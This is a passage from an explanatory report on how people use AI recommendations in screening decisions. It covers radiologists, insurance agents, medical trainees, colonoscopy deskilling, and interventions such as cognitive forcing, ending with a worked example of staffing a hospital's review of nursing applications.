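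*AutoAnalysis* also reports two findings relevant to expertise. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did, and people gained more when the AI gave an explanation. The earlier analysis found no significant effect of explanations, and the MIT Solve experiment found signs of harm. However, *AutoAnalysis* tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and studies that offer explanations differ from the rest in other ways. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that disappointing results went unpublished.

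AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A second agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90 per cent of the abstract-screening decisions it checked and 83 per cent of the full-paper decisions. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain undetected errors.

Feedback may partly explain why some human–AI combinations work better than others. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the data from the 2024 study, suggests that people and AI do better together when people receive explanations and also learn how their decisions turned out. Screeners often receive explanations without learning the outcomes of their decisions.

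### When one kind of mistake costs more

The accuracy formula treats a wrong rejection and a wrong pass as equally bad. If they aren't, an AI can make a screener more accurate and still leave the organisation worse off.

Suppose that 50 of 100 applications deserve to advance, and that an AI judges 80 of the 100 correctly. The AI is strict, so 16 of its 20 mistakes are wrong rejections and 4 are wrong passes. The novice and the expert follow the AI at the same rates as before, and without it they make both kinds of mistake equally often. A wrong pass wastes an hour of a judge's time and counts as 1 unit of harm, while a wrong rejection loses a good venture and counts as 5.

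| | Wrong rejections | Wrong passes | All mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice alone | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40 | 120 |
| Novice with AI | 15.3 | 5.7 | 21 | 82 |
| Expert alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20 | 60 |
| Expert with AI | 11.4 | 6.6 | 18 | 64 |
| AI alone | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20 | 84 |

The expert makes two fewer mistakes with the AI, but the total harm from her mistakes rises from 60 to 64 because more of them are wrong rejections. The AI makes her decisions worse overall whenever a wrong rejection does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrong pass. The novice still benefits greatly, and she now does slightly better than the AI because she catches a few of its wrong rejections. If the AI made the opposite mistakes, 4 wrong rejections and 16 wrong passes, the harm from the expert's mistakes with it would fall to 44, with the same accuracy and follow rates.

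Few screeners could say what ratio they use, but researchers can infer it from their choices. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for the probability that a patient had a condition and whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. Someone who wants to minimise costs should act when

probability / (1 − probability) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

The radiologists chose as if a false positive were about half as bad as a false negative. At that ratio, they should recommend action once the probability of disease passes one in three. With the same weighting, the strict AI would barely help the expert screener in the example, lowering the weighted error score from 30 to 29.4.

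An AI's pass mark also implies a ratio between the harm of a wrong pass and the harm of a wrong rejection. If the model's percentages were true probabilities, the 75 per cent mark in the MIT Solve experiment would minimise expected harm only if a wrong pass on a criterion were three times as bad as a wrong rejection. That ratio may not reflect how anyone at MIT Solve values a lost venture, but a screener who defers to the AI applies it whether or not she agrees with it.

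### Counting the same evidence twice

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is hard to explain with the accuracy formula, because the radiologists moved their readings towards a good AI's predictions but on average became no more accurate. The 227 radiologists read cases with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. The researchers judged the readings against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

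The AI's predictions were closer to the specialists' opinion than the estimates of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing these predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent, but brought their estimates no closer to the specialists' opinion. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The average combines gains and losses. The AI improved decisions when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and worsened them when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed the decisions of those who were already confident, often correctly, that the patient did not have the condition.

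Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to radiologists treating the AI's prediction as fresh evidence, even though it partly repeats what they have already seen in the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm on its own. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, so she should still do at least as well as she did without the AI.

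How much an AI's agreement should raise a grant screener's confidence depends on whether their judgments rest on separate evidence. Suppose half of all applications deserve to advance, and the screener and the AI each give one application a 70 per cent chance of being in that half. If they relied on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds (7 to 3, twice), which gives 49 to 9, or 84 per cent. If both relied on the same impressive paragraph about the team, the AI's estimate adds no information and she should stay at 70 per cent.

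When a radiologist and the AI rely on the same evidence, the AI's prediction can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition is rare and the AI puts its probability at 40 per cent. That prediction alone is a reason to suspect disease, but a radiologist who has already noticed the shadow that raised it may have more reason to lower her estimate, because the prediction was only 40 per cent even with the shadow included. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the best use of the prediction and their own reading would have been to lower them.

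The researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source with the equation

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × own log odds

Here the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition than if she doesn't. Someone who combined separate evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, which ignores the overlap, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88. Those weights would give 72 per cent in the grant example, which is nearly right if the AI's evidence only repeats the screener's and much too low if it is separate. Giving the AI too little weight therefore partly compensates for counting evidence twice.

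The model also predicts which readings the AI should improve. In a quarter of them, ignoring the overlap still moved the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI reduced her average error by 9.5 points on a 100-point probability scale. In 22 per cent, ignoring the overlap moved her in the wrong direction, and her error grew by 4.2 points. In the remaining half, she moved in the right direction but could overshoot, and her error grew by 3.2 points. Weighted by their frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

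The radiologists made this mistake despite their professional training. Yu and colleagues found that experience did not predict who gained from AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work by Martin (2026), which found larger gains among radiologists who had a more accurate sense of their own accuracy. For a screener using AI, this sense may matter more than additional years of experience.

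People can under-use AI for different reasons. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, compared the radiologists with people who checked facts with an AI's help. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overrated their own information. Moehring thinks the radiologists judged their own information about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. Telling screeners how often they are wrong might help those who overrate their own information, but those who underrate the AI's would need to learn how often the AI is right.

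### Insurance agents and a narrower range of performance

In *Managing Intelligence*, Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020) studied a workplace where professionals gained from AI and the weakest gained most. About 800 agents at a private US insurance exchange helped retired people choose Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run health plans for older Americans. In 2015, few agents used an AI tool. By 2017, the exchange had built one into their software and trained them to use it. The tool estimated what each plan would cost a particular customer and scored the plans.

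The exchange assigned customers to agents at random, so the researchers could measure an agent's skill by her results before the tool arrived. In 2015, customers chose plans that cost them an average of $1,260 more than their cheapest option. This excess was twice as large for the worst fifth of agents as for the best fifth. After the tool arrived, the worst fifth improved a great deal, while the best fifth hardly changed. On average, choices were $278 better than they would have been if agents and customers had weighed the plans as they did in 2015.

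The accuracy formula predicts this pattern for an AI that is good at its task. The tool corrected a common mistake. In 2015, choices were six to seven times as sensitive to the monthly premium as to a customer's expected medical bills, even though a dollar of either costs the customer the same. By 2017, the two had almost equal weight.

The agents didn't simply copy the tool. Although it ignored which doctors each plan covered, agents and customers gave the breadth of those networks about as much weight as before. The agents' knowledge of doctors was separate from the tool's cost estimates, so they had less opportunity than the radiologists to count the same evidence twice. But separate knowledge isn't always enough, since radiologists who had the clinical history, which the AI lacked, gained no more from its predictions than those without it.

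Some of the narrowing could have occurred because some agents were unlucky in 2015 and their bad luck did not last, a problem that also affects studies of radiologists' skill. The researchers tested for this and judged it very unlikely to explain the result. However, every agent received the tool, so there was no comparison group to show how the agents would have done in 2017 without it. The researchers did adjust for changes in the plans on offer, and they found no general shift towards better plans in the wider market.

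Customers' later behaviour supports the claim that choices improved. Those who took a plan the tool didn't recommend were more than twice as likely to switch the following year. Calls also became about a fifth shorter for agents at every skill level, so the best agents saved time even though their choices barely changed. All four researchers own stakes in Picwell, which makes the tool and supplied the data.

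According to the summary of the 2020 version, weaker agents with AI gave better recommendations than the best agents had given without it. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2021) omit this claim from the summary of the revised version and instead warn that better individual choices can harm the market. Such choices make sicker people more likely to end up in the most generous plans, which can make those plans harder to sustain. A tool that improves each decision can therefore have worse effects when everybody uses it.

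### A second reader with the same AI

Many screening programmes have two people read each application, expecting one to catch what the other misses. This works less well if both follow the same AI, because they will tend to make its mistakes together. For two screeners with the same follow rates, who differ from each other only by chance once they have seen the recommendation,

chance that both are wrong = *a*·(1 − f_r)² + (1 − *a*)·f_w²

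The table uses the invented novice and expert again, with the 80 per cent AI.

| Chance that both are wrong | Two novices | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the AI, independent errors | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Both see the same AI | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Same accuracy as with the AI, independent errors | 4.4% | 3.2% |

With the AI, each novice's error rate falls from 40 to 21 per cent, but the chance that two novices are both wrong falls only from 16 to about 15 per cent. It would fall to 4.4 per cent if their errors were independent, but when one makes a mistake with the AI, the other makes the same mistake 70 per cent of the time. Two experts are each slightly more accurate with the AI but more likely to both be wrong. The unaided figures for both screeners being wrong are optimistic, because real screeners also make mistakes on the same difficult applications without AI.

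Adding more readers doesn't solve the problem. A majority vote of nine novices using the same AI would be right about 80 per cent of the time, barely more often than a single novice using it, because most of the panel is wrong whenever the AI is.

The effect on good applications depends on how the organisation combines the two readers' decisions. Suppose it advances any application that at least one reader passes, and the AI is the strict one from the cost example. Two novices would lose 8 of the 50 good applications without the AI and about 12 with it. Two experts would lose 2 without it and about 4 with it. The AI would reduce the judges' work, since two novices would let through 32 weak applications without it and about 8 with it. But an organisation that added a second reader mainly to protect good applications would lose more of them if it gave both readers the AI.

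Agreement between two readers is also less reassuring when both use the same AI. A novice with the AI is wrong 21 per cent of the time. If a second novice with the same AI reaches the same decision, the chance that the decision is wrong falls only to 17 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would fall to 7 per cent.

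## Whether novices still learn to judge

An AI may improve a novice's decisions now but leave her less able to catch its mistakes five years later. The hypothetical novice was nearly as accurate as the expert when both had a good AI, but much less accurate when the AI was poor. An employer who checks accuracy only on ordinary applications would therefore see little reason to train anyone, and might not notice the lack of expertise until applications arrived that the AI handles badly.

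### How practice builds skill

People learn to judge largely through practice. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps: a learner looks for evidence in a case, applies a rule to it, acts on the answer, sees what happens and revises the rule. Mistakes are especially useful because they show where the rule fails. For example, a trainee recruiter may believe that frequent job changes are a bad sign. If she still advances a candidate who has changed jobs often, and he does well, she has a reason to revise that belief.

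A trainee who sees the AI's "reject" before reading the CV may never form a judgment of her own that an outcome could correct. Screeners also rarely learn what happened to the people they rejected, with or without AI. A trainee who follows the AI's rejections could therefore make thousands of decisions and learn very little from them.

A novice screener who doesn't see the outcome of a decision could use the AI's verdict in its place. She would then learn the AI's standards, which helps if they are better than hers, but she would also learn its mistakes. If the AI scores first-time founders too low, she may keep doing the same when she screens without it.

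However, a beginner who practises alone may not learn much either. He and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem because people need some idea of which features matter before they can learn from experience, and beginners don't have one. An AI that points out the relevant features gives them examples to start from.

Earlier studies that He and colleagues review found both harm and benefit. School students who had used a chatbot that gave complete solutions to maths problems did worse once they lost access to it. Programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library understood it less well, particularly if they had let the AI write or fix the code. But professional Go players made better decisions in unaided tournament play after studying a stronger program's moves. He and colleagues attribute the harm to complete answers that people could adopt without working through the problem.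 A screener can adopt a bare "pass" or "reject" in the same way.

### The lung-cancer experiments

He and colleagues ran two experiments at a large teaching hospital in China, with 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing from scans. Everyone attended an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether the nodule (a small growth in the lung) in each of 30 CT scans was benign or malignant, and rated their confidence. The correct answers did not depend on expert opinion, because laboratory tests after surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign ones.

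The AI outlined the nodule in green, gave the probability that it was malignant and listed seven features, such as its volume and location. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Trainees could always see the scan and knew that the AI made mistakes. The best 3 per cent of trainees won a cash prize.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly divided 336 trainees into four equal groups. One group had the AI during the workshop, one during diagnosis, one during both and one during neither.

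| Correct diagnoses | Workshop without AI | Workshop with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without AI | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Diagnosis with AI | 75.5% | 81.3% |

The top row shows what trainees had learned, since neither group had the AI during diagnosis. The AI workshop raised their accuracy by 3.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one more correct diagnosis in 30. Having the AI during diagnosis helped more, and having it in both the workshop and diagnosis helped most, but even that group was 2 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

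The other workshop covered the same ten cases without the AI's outlines, features or probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that annotated examples taught more than plain ones, but a radiologist's annotations might have worked just as well as the AI's.

The AI also changed which mistakes trainees made. Trainees who never had it caught 79 per cent of the cancers, while those who had it only during diagnosis caught 71 per cent but were more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms. Trainees who had the AI in both phases caught 83 per cent and still raised fewer false alarms than those who never had it. For a screener who worries most about wrong rejections, the share of cancers caught is a stronger argument for training with the AI than overall accuracy is.

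He and colleagues conclude that the AI workshop made trainees better at judging when to follow the AI and when to override it, but their main figures support only half of that conclusion.

| Trainees who had AI during diagnosis | Workshop without AI | Workshop with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| Discrimination | 43.9 points | 50.0 points |

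The AI workshop led trainees to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more wrong ones. The researchers do find more overriding of wrong recommendations when they count the AI's verdict as "malignant" only at a probability of 95 per cent or more, but this is weak evidence that training helped people catch the AI's mistakes. That definition raises the number of scans the AI gets wrong from 5 to 13, and at least eight of the 13 are cancers to which the AI gave a probability between 50 and 95 per cent. A trainee who agreed with the AI that such a nodule was probably malignant would count as having overridden it.

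The workshop with AI improved trainees' sense of their own accuracy. Among those who diagnosed without AI, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10.2 points after this workshop and 13.6 after the ordinary one.

The second experiment, with 240 new trainees, tested whether people also learn from an AI while they use it. One group never had the AI. Another had it only for the first 15 scans. The third had a reduced version in the workshop, which showed only the outline and the probability, and had no AI during diagnosis. The table covers the last 15 scans, which everyone diagnosed alone. It also shows how often a majority vote of three trainees from the same group would have been right.

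| Correct diagnoses on scans 16 to 30, without AI | One trainee | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Never had AI | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| Reduced AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Full AI for scans 1 to 15 | 87.7% | 93.2% |

When working without the AI, trainees who had practised with it were 9.9 points more accurate than those who had never had it. This is strong evidence against the idea that being given a verdict always prevents learning. On the first 15 scans, the trainees went against 76 per cent of the AI's wrong verdicts and only 14 per cent of its right ones, so they were not simply copying it. He and colleagues point out that seeing an AI's prediction is not the same as learning the true outcome, but disagreeing with it can still prompt a learner to look again.

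Practising with the AI seems to teach more than watching a workshop with it, but the comparison is uneven. The practice group saw 15 annotated scans with all the features, just before the unaided ones, while the workshop group saw ten with less information. The researchers say that the reduced version taught less than the full version in the first experiment, but the reduced version raised unaided accuracy by more (4.7 points against 3.2). The trainees and test scans differed, so these results can't show which version is better. The experiment also doesn't show whether the benefit of practice lasts for weeks or months.

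Combining the votes of three trainees helps to show whether they learned to make the same mistakes. In the first experiment, voting raised accuracy by 2.7 points among trainees who never had the AI and by 2.3 points among those who had it only in the workshop. The gain was 7.1 points for those who had it only during diagnosis and 7.5 points for those who had it in both phases. The votes of trainees who had it in both phases were right 88.8 per cent of the time, more often than the AI alone.

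This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which a second novice with the same AI added little, because those hypothetical novices followed 85 per cent of the AI's wrong recommendations. These trainees followed only about a third, so they didn't all repeat its mistakes. Trainees without AI already shared many mistakes, especially taking harmless nodules for cancer. The workshop gave everyone the same annotated examples, which made each trainee more accurate without making their remaining mistakes more varied.

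### Losing a skill already learned

An expert who uses AI may lose some of her existing skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and turned it on or off depending on the date.

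In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the examinations they did without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes at the time could explain the decline. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, though the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding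 that AI alone was responsible.

Two other results from the study make the loss of skill less certain. With the AI turned on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the original rate. The AI may have only partly made up for lost skill, but different patients or a heavier workload could have lowered the rates both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

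Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, propose a different interpretation, skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on an AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This becomes dangerous if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI fails. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

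Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
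| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

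The study is less reassuring about learning. About 17 months separated the first and last phases for the less experienced doctors, who might have improved over that time anyway. Finding no change could therefore mean that the AI slowed their learning. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 examinations, which makes such a slowdown less likely. But three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

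The concern is that trainees may never acquire the skill. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite evidence in the same correspondence that doctors move their eyes over less of the image when AI is on. Experienced doctors already know how to search the bowel wall, but a trainee may learn to wait for the AI's marks.

### Learning to screen with AI

None of these studies followed trainee recruiters, graders or grant reviewers, so applying their results to screening is an inference. The lung-cancer experiments show that AI can teach beginners to judge without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports similar evidence from a smaller medical pilot, in which trainees and junior radiologists taught with AI generally outscored those taught traditionally over four rounds of training and exams. The pilot also tracked two junior radiologists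 individually. The one with AI support improved from 87.5 to 96 per cent, mostly by the second exam, while the one without fell at first and then reached 94 per cent. AI may therefore have helped mainly by speeding up learning, though two people are too few to establish that.

Trainee screeners would probably learn less from an AI than the medical trainees did. A green outline shows where to look on a scan, but a verdict on quality without reasons doesn't show a screener what to look at in the application, and written reasons may point to the wrong thing. The medical trainees also had a prize to compete for, whereas a screener with hundreds of applications to clear has a reason to just copy the verdict. Whether screeners do this may depend partly on how much they trust the AI, since the recruiters slowed down when their AI was less accurate.

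The evidence favours letting novices practise on real cases with an AI, while they can see the case and its relevant features, and then withdrawing the AI to check what they can do alone. Using AI only in the workshop also helped, but apparently less. Neither lung-cancer experiment tested the unaided skill of people who had kept the AI throughout, which is how an organisation would normally use it.

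Asking a novice for her own judgment before she sees the AI's should help too, because seeing the AI's verdict first can remove the step of judging the case herself. In earlier work that He and colleagues cite, AI help impeded learning when it came before people had tried to understand the task. Their own experiments didn't compare the two orders, so the support for asking first comes from that earlier work and the general account of how people learn.

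The practice cases should also have answers that someone has verified without the AI. Otherwise, a trainee may learn only to predict what the AI will recommend. Verified answers are hard to get for job performance.

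## Assigning people and AI in a screening process

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 applications for nursing posts. It has eight novice screeners from its personnel office, two senior nurses who have hired for years, and an AI that recommends "pass" or "reject" for each application. Reading an application closely takes about five minutes, so reading them all would take about 83 hours. The two nurses can spare about 25 hours between them. The hospital has to decide which questions to leave to the AI, which applications to give the nurses, and how far to trust the novices with the rest.

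### Measuring reliance with known errors

The hospital should test its screeners before assigning them, because neither job title nor years of service shows who will catch the AI's mistakes. It needs about 100 old applications whose correct verdicts were established without the AI, for instance by several senior nurses elsewhere who judged them separately and agreed. The hospital shuffles the applications for each screener, so that neither half is harder on average. Each screener judges 50 without AI, then the other 50 with AI verdicts. The hospital deliberately makes ten of those AI verdicts wrong, in ways that a reader could discover from the application.

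The first half shows how accurate the screener is without AI, and the second half shows how often she follows the AI's 40 right verdicts and its ten wrong ones. If the hospital also prepares AI verdicts for the first half but hides them from her, it can see how often her answers match them anyway.

Ten wrong AI verdicts are too few to assess one person reliably. A novice who normally follows 85 per cent of wrong verdicts has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting at least four of the ten by luck. Among eight such novices, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. The hospital should therefore retest anyone who does well before giving her more responsibility. The group average is more reliable because it draws on 80 decisions. A follow rate of 85 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more because the novices all judge the same applications.

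Planting more errors would make the test more precise, but screeners who keep seeing errors may stop trusting the AI. The hospital would then be measuring how they treat a worse AI than the one it uses. The test also takes 83 hours if ten people judge 100 applications each, which is as long as one reading of the whole round, so it makes sense only if the hospital will use the same AI several times.

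Suppose the two groups perform like the hypothetical novice and expert in the earlier calculations. Working alone, the novices are right 60 per cent of the time and the nurses 80 per cent. The novices follow 95 per cent of the AI's right verdicts and 85 per cent of its wrong ones, while the nurses follow 90 per cent of the right verdicts and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. The hospital also compares the AI's original verdicts with the agreed answers and finds that the AI is right on 90 per cent of conventional applications but only 50 per cent of unusual ones, such as those from people who trained abroad or are returning after a long break.

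### Dividing the applications

The AI can settle some questions alone. It looks up each applicant's licence in the official register and finds a valid one for 850 of the 1,000. Nobody needs to check these, because a match in the register is good evidence and the applicant only moves on to the next question. A novice checks the other 150 applications against the register and finds 30 licences that the AI missed, perhaps because the applicants had changed their names. This work takes five hours, at two minutes per application, and requires no knowledge of nursing.

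The hospital shouldn't let the AI by itself reject applicants on quality. Zhao and Wei coded 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that an AI could safely make final employment decisions by itself. This gap in the evidence doesn't prove that people would decide better.

The licence check leaves 880 applications, 660 conventional and 220 unusual. The table shows how many wrong decisions the hospital can expect from different arrangements if follow rates stay the same for both kinds.

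| Conventional applications (660) | Unusual applications (220) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI | Novices with AI | 185 |
| Novices with AI | Nurses with AI | 152 |
| Novices with AI | Nurses without AI | 130 |
| AI alone | Nurses without AI | 110 |

If the nurses instead read a random 220 applications with the AI, the hospital would make 178 wrong decisions, only slightly fewer than with no nurses. The nurses help most with the unusual applications, where the AI is often wrong and the novices still follow it. The nurses should read these without seeing the AI's recommendation, because the AI is right on only half of them, well below the 75 per cent accuracy at which it starts to help the nurses. The table assumes that the nurses stay 80 per cent accurate on unusual applications, which may be optimistic.

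The last row is a problem for anyone who wants a person to check every verdict, because on conventional applications the novices make 20 more mistakes than the AI would make alone. At their present follow rates, neither the novices nor the nurses can improve on an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. A novice could improve on it if she rejected half of the wrong verdicts and only 5 per cent of the right ones. If she did that in two separate tests, the hospital could let her decide conventional applications alone. The others need a better way of working or someone to check their overrides.

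### Slowing people down and asking for reasons

The hospital wants its novices to reject more wrong verdicts without also rejecting more right ones. Three experiments measured both effects.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing*, adding a step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. They recruited 260 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and kept 199 for the analysis. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the AI's input.

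Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, adapted the idea to writing. Students in a data science course at a US university drafted a research proposal, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions. The researchers had designed four of them to be flawed, for example by citing invented research or proposing irrelevant data. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another 64 also had to write a short reason each time.

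Puppart and Aru (2025) tried teaching instead of a change to the interface in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 pupils spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

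| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, advice shown at once | about 72% | 64% | about 8 points |
| Meals, cognitive forcing | about 67% | 48% | about 19 points |
| Writing, accept or reject only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Writing, with written reasons | 86% | 41% | 45 points |
| Puzzles, general introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Puzzles, AI literacy text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

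The two "about" figures for right advice in the meals experiment are calculated from participants' overall scores. They suggest that cognitive forcing made people slightly less likely to follow the AI when it was right and much less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the small loss on right advice cancelled most of the larger gain on wrong advice. Participants picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with cognitive forcing and 56 per cent without it. On the questions where the AI was wrong, participants with cognitive forcing were right only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI.

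The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a delay. Other evidence on judging first is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. But the evaluators in Ghana also graded first, then kept their own grades in most disagreements, at the expense of good candidates. Judging first also requires screeners to read every application properly, which is the work the AI was supposed to reduce. Reading the hospital's conventional applications would take 55 hours, whereas a 30-second delay before each verdict would add five and a half hours of waiting. The hospital may still want novices to judge first on some applications, to give them practice and to record how often they defer.

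Cognitive forcing may also help some novices more than others. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoyed mental effort chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing and 2 per cent without. For the other participants, the rate was 6 per cent with forcing and 3 per cent without, a difference that could have been due to chance. All the participants were lay people. The nearest evidence on professionals that Buçinca and colleagues cite comes from studies of clinicians diagnosing patients, where forcing steps at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias.

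Written reasons had the most selective effect. Students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and the small rise in their acceptance of sound ones was not statistically significant. The extra work was modest. Among students who didn't simply accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to five, or about 22 seconds more per decision. If the hospital's novices took the same extra time, they would need about four more hours for 660 applications. If written reasons also reduced how often the novices followed wrong verdicts by 24 percentage points, mistakes on those applications would fall from 86 to 70, though the AI alone would make only 66.

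That forecast may be too hopeful. The students were learning the subject, so they were neither experts nor complete outsiders, and half of the suggestions were flawed, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Many of the reasons they wrote for accepting flawed suggestions were empty, such as "it's reasonable". Others repeated the AI's case for the change. Tao and colleagues found that students who rejected the illogical interpretation of results usually explained what was wrong with it, but when a suggestion didn't suit the task, many just called it unnecessary. Having to write a reason can make a novice use what she knows, but she won't learn from it that a particular hospital's training deserves more weight than the AI gives it.

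A screener with hundreds of applications to review could type "strong candidate" repeatedly. The hospital could instead ask her to copy the line from the application that supports her decision. That is harder to fake, but Tao and colleagues didn't test that version.

### Short courses in AI literacy

The pupils who read the literacy text became more suspicious of ChatGPT without becoming better at spotting its mistakes. Their rate of rejecting right answers nearly doubled, from 19 to 37 per cent. The sample of 36 pupils was too small to rule out a useful effect on wrong answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from following wrong answers roughly 27 percentage points less often to 13 points more often. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. In the other,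 a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

A warning about particular cases gives people something to act on, which a general call for scepticism does not. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* reports that calls for scepticism didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. So instead of telling its novices that AI makes mistakes, the hospital would do better to tell them that the AI is right on only half of the applications from people trained abroad.

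Longer training with practice may work better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they tried out prompts, judged the answers and revised the prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot and could use a suggested prompt or write their own. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor suggested prompts, against 66.7 per cent for those who had not. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good ones (74.4 against 79.2 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

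The study doesn't establish that the workshop made pupils more selective, because the difference between its effects on poor and good prompts was not statistically significant. The school also assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly, and the researchers left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Accepting a prompt is also a different decision from accepting a verdict. After using a poor prompt, 59 per cent of the trained pupils asked the chatbot a follow-up question, compared with 28 per cent of the others, which may be the more relevant result for screening. Asking such questions is close to what Lane and colleagues mean by AI interaction expertise, and the result suggests that people can learn some of it in an afternoon.

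Training can also target people's views of their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people who overestimated their performance relied too little on an AI, and a tutorial helped to correct this. But some people who had underestimated themselves became overconfident or averse to the AI after the tutorial. The hospital can show each screener her own test results, including how often she rejected correct AI verdicts, instead of giving everyone the same lesson.

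An organization shouldn't choose people to oversee its AI screening by asking who knows the most about AI. In a study described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, nearly everyone overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated the most.

### Reasons, uncertainty and a second reader

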